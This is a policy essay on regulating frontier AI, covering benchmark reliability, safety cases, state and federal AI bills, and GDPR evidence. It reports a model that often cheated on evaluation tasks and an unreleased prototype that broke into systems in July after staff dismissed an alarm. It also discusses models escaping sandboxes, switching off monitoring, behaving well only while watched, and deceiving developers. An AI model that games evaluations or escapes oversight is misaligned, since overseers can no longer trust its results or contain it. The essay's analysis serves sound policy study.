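METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers mostly pay skilled people to do a set of tasks and time them. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to its results to find the horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

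In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had explained in March that the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Fitting a different but reasonable curve could lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35%.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on the tasks. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

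| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. A law covering every model with a horizon above 24 hours would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under the first method but would under the other two. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust, and a court would probably agree.

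A single figure also hides large differences between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Tests also become less reliable over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, was once the standard test of coding ability. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) said the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen the problems during training. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that one of its models often failed. The blog Useful Machines reports that 59.4% of these had serious faults in the tests or the descriptions, and that some tests rejected correct answers.

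That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the set. If no model could solve any of them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to only 80.9% in six months, but progress may have appeared to slow partly because few fair problems were left to solve.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied answers from the projects' records.

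Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. But a test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, so a regulator relying on that test might allow the release of a dangerous model.

A government can still check how much computing a developer used, whether the developer reported an incident on time, and whether an outside team managed to steal its model weights in a test. These are sound subjects for rules, but they cover size and precautions, and a company could comply with rules on all of them while its model remained one that nobody understands.

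### Arguing that a system is safe

A law can require a safety case instead of setting one test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar proposal for AI, based on nuclear regulation, that would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance.

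Suppose a developer wants to run a new model inside the company and claims the model will not break into anyone else's computers. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Poor results on hacking tests would support the first, and a hired team's failed attempts to escape the sandbox would support the second. The third is the hardest to support, because a model might behave well only while it is being watched. A reviewer looks for the weakest step in the argument. When a benchmark is no longer useful, the developer has to find better evidence, but Congress does not have to amend the law.

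The reviewer also has to ask whether the safeguards could fail together. If a sandbox fails once in 100 attempts and the monitoring misses one escape in 100, the chance of an unnoticed escape is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

This is right only if the two failures are independent. If the flaw that lets a model escape also lets it switch off the monitoring, the chance of both failures is close to one in 100. Monitoring also depends on people, and OpenAI's staff dismissed a genuine alarm two weeks before the July break-in.

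Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger, but the people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe and treated the document as a formality. An AI developer with a product to launch would be at least as tempted to do the same.

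A safety case therefore still depends on good measurement, and OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case. The main advantage of a safety case is that reviewers can criticize the whole chain of reasoning, so one bad test need not decide the result. To benefit from this, a government needs reviewers who can follow the argument, a published limit on acceptable risk, and the power to reject a safety case.

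### Fast change, many uses and open borders

A rule can also become obsolete when the product changes. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and set a speed limit of 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed 12 to 14 tons, but the law later applied to cars weighing about one ton. Parliament did not raise the limit to 14 miles per hour until 1896. Some commentators blame the delay for Britain's loss of an early lead in carmaking, though that is hard to prove.

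An AI rule could just as easily become too weak. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a forecast that the cost of such a large training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill would then no longer have covered such a model, even though the model would have been no less dangerous. State officials could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but they could not have lowered the cost threshold.

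Another objection is that AI has too many uses for one set of rules. Arkoudas argues in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that regulating all AI makes as little sense as regulating all software. Governments already set special rules for the software in nuclear reactors, and nobody wants the same rules for a word processor. The Spectator Australia prefers the way governments regulated electricity, industry by industry, to the way the United States regulated atomic energy, which it put under a single commission in 1946.

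That argument is convincing for AI in hospitals or banks, where existing regulators know the work. But it doesn't cover harm that happens before a model has any customers, such as the July break-in, which no industry-specific regulator would have been responsible for preventing. A government can leave most uses to existing agencies and still write rules for the few companies that train frontier models.

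AI is harder to control at borders than CFCs were. The ozone treaty could restrict trade because CFCs were shipped in containers, whereas a stolen or published model can be sent as a file. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI carries some of the same irreversible risks as nuclear technology but spreads far more easily. Many proposals therefore focus on chips, as nuclear inspectors focus on uranium. Hatz reports that this comparison is limited because chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect, and because nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to releasing a trained model's weights.

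### Whether comparisons decide the answer in advance

Some critics think that choosing a comparison for AI amounts to choosing a policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 descriptions of AI and the policies they suggest. Describing AI as a product, for example, suggests that it needs safety standards, while describing it as a weapon suggests that it needs treaties. The report cites a 2011 experiment in which a comparison influenced people's views but didn't determine them. People who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher law enforcement than those who read about it as a "virus", but most of the second group favoured it too.

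Writers often compare AI to whichever product suits their case. Bhide (2024), who doubts that AI threatens humanity, compares it to telephones and vaccines, which developed gradually. Just Security compares it to plastics, which spread through the economy before anyone had a good way to clean them up. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, in The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, suggests reviewing AI in advance, much as drug trials are reviewed, because a recall might come too late. Each comparison reflects something real about AI, but none is enough to determine what the law should be.

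*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls comparing AI to previously regulated products an "analogy trap" and argues that policies fail because they treat AI as an instrument. It proposes treating AI systems as actors in society instead. But this also relies on a comparison, to people and institutions, that has its own assumptions.

In an abstract published by RIIPL, a Rutgers University institute, the law professor Ellen Goodman suggests that AI law will have to borrow from many precedents without committing to one. Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, for example by showing which policies won't work.

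The lessons most likely to apply to AI, despite its differences from earlier products, are about companies and officials, who behave in much the same way whatever the product. An inspector told only to make sure that a boiler or an AI model is "safe" will apply their own standard. A company will hesitate to pay for a precaution that its rivals can skip. Experts with money in an industry are poor judges of it, and people hide mistakes when they would suffer for admitting them.

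Lessons that depend on the product carry over less well to AI. A numerical limit on exhaust can stay useful for decades, while a limit based on an AI benchmark may not last a year. Border controls work much better for cars than for files. Congress took 33 years, from 1838 to 1871, to pass a workable steamboat law, but the worst accident then could destroy only one boat.

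## The AI rules that exist and those proposed

In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one rule specific enough to enforce. Legislators have since written several, with thresholds, deadlines and fines. Most require a developer to plan for catastrophe, publish the plan and report accidents, but few let an official keep a model off the market.

| | Who is covered | What they must do | Who checks | Largest penalty | Can anyone stop a model? |
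|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the Commission can demand its withdrawal |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | State officials | $1 million per violation | No |
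| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | An office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies that signed | Keep internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in tiers | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents; pass outside checks | Auditors, the Commerce Department, attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
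| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Frontier developers | Keep a safety plan; report incidents; accept an outside check | Federal officials and outside reviewers | Civil penalties | Yes, in an emergency |

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large and expensive model to write a safety plan before training it, build in a way to shut it down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned the release of any such model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

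Companies that publish their model weights objected that they could not shut down other people's copies or control how others modified them. Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but critics still feared that developers would be liable for what others did with a model. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such safety rules. Investors warned that start-ups would leave the state.

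Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He said a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

Governor Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. But a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits, so those provisions probably led to the veto.

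### What the states require now

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If somebody may be about to die, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

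The duty to follow the plan gives a company's own promises some legal force, because the attorney general can now sue if it breaks them. But the company writes the plan and can change it by publishing a reason, so it can limit its risk of being sued by promising little. The $1 million fine is also small for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, which takes in that much about every ten minutes.

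The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties similar to California's, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article by two members of Congress, groups all three states' efforts as measures on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers.

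California added two more laws on outside checks of AI in 2026. SB 813 originally proposed that the state recognise private organisations to certify AI models, and it would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. Such checks could help with a weakness in SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to hire an auditor.

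In November the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, argues that emergency shutdown powers are of little use unless officials know what evidence would justify using them and someone has tested the procedure.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

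The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026. Makers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its maker must then also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

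Most of these duties are broad, so a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

The Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. The law is much stronger than California's, but a company still does not need permission to release a general-purpose model.

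However, the act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. It might therefore hardly have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was mostly the work of an unreleased research prototype.

The act comes closer to prior approval for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and some medical devices. The provider must complete an assessment before selling the system, though in many cases it may do the assessment itself. Those duties do not yet apply.

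### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it defined catastrophic risk using California's thresholds of harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

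Every six months, a licensed auditor with full access to the developer's records, staff and systems would have checked whether the developer was following its safety plan. States would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models. After three years, that restriction and the federal duties would have expired unless Congress renewed them.

On 23 July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 9925, called the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It is a stand-alone version of one part of the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports, and leaves out the draft's chapters on jobs, research and other matters. The *FRONTIER Act* also replaces the six-monthly audit with two different checks.

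A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own plan. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a licensed body that would judge whether the plan and the precautions were good enough. Counting spending as well as revenue extends the rules to a company that builds powerful models before it has many customers, though a laboratory with no revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties.

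To pass the tougher check, a developer must reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That sounds reasonable, but it could let a company skip a precaution worth taking. In the earlier example, a company ran a 1% yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster. The expected damage is

0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion a year

If the company's models bring benefits of $500 billion a year, they pass the test. The company could halve the risk for $50 billion, which would save the world $100 billion, but the test would not require it to. A better test would be whether any affordable precaution would do more good than it costs. The government could partly fix this through the minimum requirements it must write within 180 days under the bill.

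A stranger flaw is that the computing threshold could be raised but not lowered. An official in the Commerce Department would review it at least every two years, taking better training methods into account. If computing needs keep falling at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Even if the official could see that such a model was dangerous, they would have no power to bring it under the law.

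The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains the bill's strongest provision, which is in section 8. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

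The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The lack of this power is a serious gap. An assessor might find a company's precautions inadequate months before anyone could call the danger imminent, and the company could fix the problem most easily then.

### Would these rules have covered the July break-in?

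Under California's law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which a company's lawyers could dispute at length.

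The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so any loss of control of a frontier model would count. The July break-in would very likely qualify if the model used enough computing. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI, whose staff dismissed an alarm in late June, might have decided it had nothing to report.

An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The damage in July was minimal, and the bill would require a foreseeable risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, not counting losses in share value. The secretary would have had to predict that the next attack would be far worse.

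Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the July break-in. Such a rule might require developers to have an outside team attack a sandbox before they run dangerous tests in it. That would be a better response to the break-in than requiring developers to publish a plan.

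A separate Republican proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, deals only with reporting. Developers would have seven days to report a model that tried to evade oversight or resist being shut down, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a model, but it would make it harder for a company to keep an incident quiet for weeks.

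### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Congress can preempt state law by setting a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did, and New York gives them 72 hours. If the federal law is a ceiling, New York's shorter deadline is void. If it is a floor, New York can keep its deadline, but another state could not give developers 30 days.

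The technology industry first tried to block state AI rules with almost no federal rules to replace them. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. A later attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

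Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order can't repeal a statute, but lawsuits and withheld money can make states reconsider.

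There is some evidence that federal and industry pressure can change or stop state AI laws. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it but before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. In Utah, the White House told a Republican legislature that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite an industry request for a veto.

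The best argument for a federal ceiling on state AI rules is that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. If fifty states require different tests and reports, a developer may spend more time on paperwork than on safety, and the strictest state effectively sets policy for the rest. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

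The laws in those counts range from rules on political deepfakes to rules on government software, and only a handful deal with catastrophic risk. California's and New York's frontier laws are similar enough that one safety plan could probably satisfy both, so the objection to a patchwork of state laws is stronger against future laws than against these two.

Opponents of a ceiling argue that Congress acts slowly and states have often acted first. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft took "the current floor on state AI legislation" and made it a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Democratic commission in the House rejected the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress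 Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The July bill has narrower preemption. States could not impose new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the bill drops the draft's three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress changed the law.

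A federal ceiling would be easier to defend if the federal rules could adapt. Under this bill, officials could not lower the computing threshold when smaller models became dangerous, and the ceiling might stop states from covering those models themselves.

### The revisions of November

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set minimum standards. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

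A federal floor avoids the main danger of a federal ceiling, but someone has to decide which law is stronger. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only when someone has been injured, while federal law allows 15 days and covers every loss of control. The state law has a shorter deadline but a narrower scope. Unless the bill specifies whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions, a court will have to decide.

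The same day, Trahan's colleagues Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties, with a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. It too would be "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy is a Utah Republican, so support for state rules is not limited to Democrats.

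Neither November proposal has published bill text yet. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day its sponsors introduced it, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both houses pass it. A new version would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could act at once and justify the decision afterwards. Anthropic's version protects companies better against a reckless official, but a court hearing takes time, and the bill would apply only when a disaster was already near.

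Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than his company's bill. Besides giving the government authority to block unsafe models, it suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A waiting period is easy to enforce because it requires no judgement about whether the model is safe, but it helps only if somebody uses the time to look for problems.

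### Which rules require permission

None of the American laws in the table requires prior approval, nor do the two leading federal proposals. A developer that follows SB 53 can disclose a serious risk in its report and release the model anyway. The European rules and the FRONTIER Act are stricter because officials could intervene, but the developer may go ahead until they do.

Several bills would make developers wait for federal approval. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy testing programme that would bar companies from selling an advanced system until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill from Sanders and Casar would also require federal approval after its pause ended.

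Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes further still. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a charter, renewed every ten years, and that Congress would vote on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in government laboratories before release. Congress is poorly suited to judging a safety case, and lobbying might influence its votes more than the safety of a company's model. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear which businesses would need a charter.

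The American government has already forced models offline without any of these laws. In June 2026, its export controls forced Anthropic to end public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties asked what the legal basis was. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls by the end of the month but kept the right to reconsider.

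The FRONTIER Act would therefore limit the government's power as well as add to it. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. They could still give another reason, such as an ordinary threat to national security, so the bill might not have prevented June's order. But a developer facing a section 8 order would at least get written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date.

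### Evidence that anyone is complying

The White House Accord of 29 September has the weakest enforcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to keep internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The accord has no legal penalty of its own, though the Federal Trade Commission might treat it as deception if a company falsely told customers that it followed the accord.

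The binding laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a developer under its rules for frontier or general-purpose models. That might mean companies are complying, or that officials are still learning how to investigate them. New York has not yet been able to enforce its law.

Published safety plans and model reports show that companies are producing the documents, but reveal less about whether they follow them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document for California while working from another. An audit should catch that kind of discrepancy, but SB 53 does not require one.

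Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents developers report, without naming the companies. A low number of incidents will be hard to interpret, partly because a break-in that injured nobody may not count as a reportable incident.

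## What regulation does to innovation, competition and the race with China

Opponents predict that laws on frontier AI will slow innovation, protect the largest companies from competition and let China overtake the United States. These laws are too new for anyone to have measured such effects. Economists have had longer to study Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, and opponents often cite their results.

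Under the GDPR, a company that handles the personal data of people in the European Union must protect that data, have a legal basis for using it, such as consent, and let people see, correct and erase it. The law applies wherever the company is based. The largest fine is 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

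The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of total usage, so most people would hardly have missed them. The new apps that never appeared may be a greater loss, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. In a model of the app market, consumers eventually lose an estimated 32% or so of the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

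The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. The GDPR affected developers all over the world, so the researchers could not find a comparable unaffected market. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, while the figure for developers in six distant countries, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues took the similar rates as a sign of how far the law reached, but the rates would also be similar if something else had removed the apps.

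Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google itself removed many of the apps that disappeared from its store around the time the GDPR took effect. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and in 2018 it purged outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 500,000 apps had gone by the end of April, before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

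Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data, such as a user's location, were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter. A privacy law could explain the difference, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because the number of new apps in Apple's store fell by half too. Both declines began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR probably stopped some apps, but this study can't establish that it halved the number of new ones.

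### The investors who held back

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) uses a better comparison. It compares the change in investment in European start-ups after the law took effect with the change in the United States over the same period.

Suppose European start-ups made 100 investment deals a month before the law and 80 after it, while American start-ups went from 100 to 108. The method assumes that Europe would also have reached 108 without the law, so it attributes a loss of 28 deals a month to the law, or 26% of the 108.

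The researchers' actual estimate is close to that. Their first draft, with only about four months of data after GDPR took effect, found 17.6% fewer deals a week. The published version, covering January 2014 to April 2019, found 26.1% fewer deals a month, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

This method overstates the effect if something else helped American start-ups at the same time, such as the corporate tax cut of January 2018. But a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so the tax cut is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The effect was also larger where a privacy law would be expected to matter most. Deals fell by about 31% for start-ups that relied heavily on data, and by more for companies selling to consumers than for those selling to businesses.

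*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that depend heavily on personal data with industries that don't, because a general slump in European investment should affect both. In the data-heavy industries, European funding rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

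These studies are fairly good evidence that the GDPR reduced investment in European start-ups, at least for a year. They can't show whether the investors later came back. Fewer deals also don't necessarily mean that society lost anything, because lawmakers wanted to discourage some kinds of business, such as secretly selling people's locations. None of the estimates subtracts the value of the privacy people gained.

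### A rule for every firm and a rule for a few

The GDPR is a poor guide to the paperwork costs of a frontier AI law, because it applies to almost every firm with customers in Europe. If complying with a law costs any company $200,000, an app developer that takes in $400,000 a year spends half its revenue on compliance, while a company that takes in $50 billion spends 0.0004%.

Most small companies have no duties under New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. A company that trains its own model above the computing threshold has some duties even if its revenue is below $500 million, but few small companies could afford such training.

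Opponents and supporters of frontier AI laws have produced surprisingly similar estimates of the cost. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, asked several language models how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the original RAISE bill. Their answers for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $200 an hour, the highest answer comes to

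2,810 × $200 = $562,000

The original bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so this is at most about 0.6% of the training cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which favoured stricter European rules, put the cost of a demanding draft of the AI Act at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model.

Neither estimate is reliable. Rinehart relied on chatbots, whose answers varied widely, and The Future Society made its estimate before the EU had finalised the law. But even if the true costs were five times the estimates, the paperwork would cost less than 7% of what a developer spends on a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that current frontier training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and projects that models in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion.

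Broader AI rules can cost far more in total. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a bill that one state agency feared might cover Excel workbooks. The results suggested a cost of $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, and a total for the economy of anywhere from billions to low trillions of dollars. That total is too uncertain to be of much use, but the burden would clearly be of a different kind from that of a law for half a dozen developers.

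In 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act that it expected to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that more than half of the savings would come from dropping a duty on companies to make sure their staff understood AI. That duty applied to ordinary businesses that used AI, and it had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Commission also admitted that some compliance costs could be higher than it had first estimated, though official forecasts for older rules more often overestimated costs.

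The delay caused by a frontier law could matter much more than the paperwork. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay to AI's benefits cost about $41 billion. Companies that build on a frontier model would have to wait too, even though the law exempted them. The GDPR studies don't measure this cost, because the GDPR doesn't generally make companies wait for official approval.

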